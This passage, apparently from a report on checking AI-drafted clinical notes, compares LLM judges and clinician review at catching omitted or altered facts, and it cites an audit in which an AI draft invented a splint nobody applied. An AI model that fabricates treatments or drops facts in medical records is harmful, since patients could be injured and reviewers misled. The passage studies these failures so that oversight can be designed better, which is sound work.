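An ordinary judge does little better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one flawed. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Running the judge eight times and combining the scores did not make it usable on single notes.

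It helped to list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appears in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. If 1,000 of 10,000 notes lacked a fact, their detection rates would give these results:

| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 246 | 243 | 50% |
| All facts in one prompt | 369 | 558 | 40% |

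At least 631 of the flawed notes would still pass, so this check can't replace a clinician. The thresholds set on the benchmark did not carry over to real notes from commercial products, so a hospital would need its own labelled notes.

Clinicians miss errors as well. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. Clinicians may also approve content they haven't checked. Those surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. If they catch 44% of the errors in the part they check, they catch about 31% overall.

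Still, a repeated omission can injure patients, so full approval is easier to justify here than for a tutor. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that editing a draft takes an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, close to the five minutes assumed in the workload. The clinician should see the list of possibly missing facts next to the draft. Auditors should read the transcript before the summary, because they can't tell from a fluent summary what is missing. Summaries that nobody has compared with the transcript should stay out of the training data.

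The reviewer's experience matters too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who edited that draft, only the least experienced left the splint in the text.
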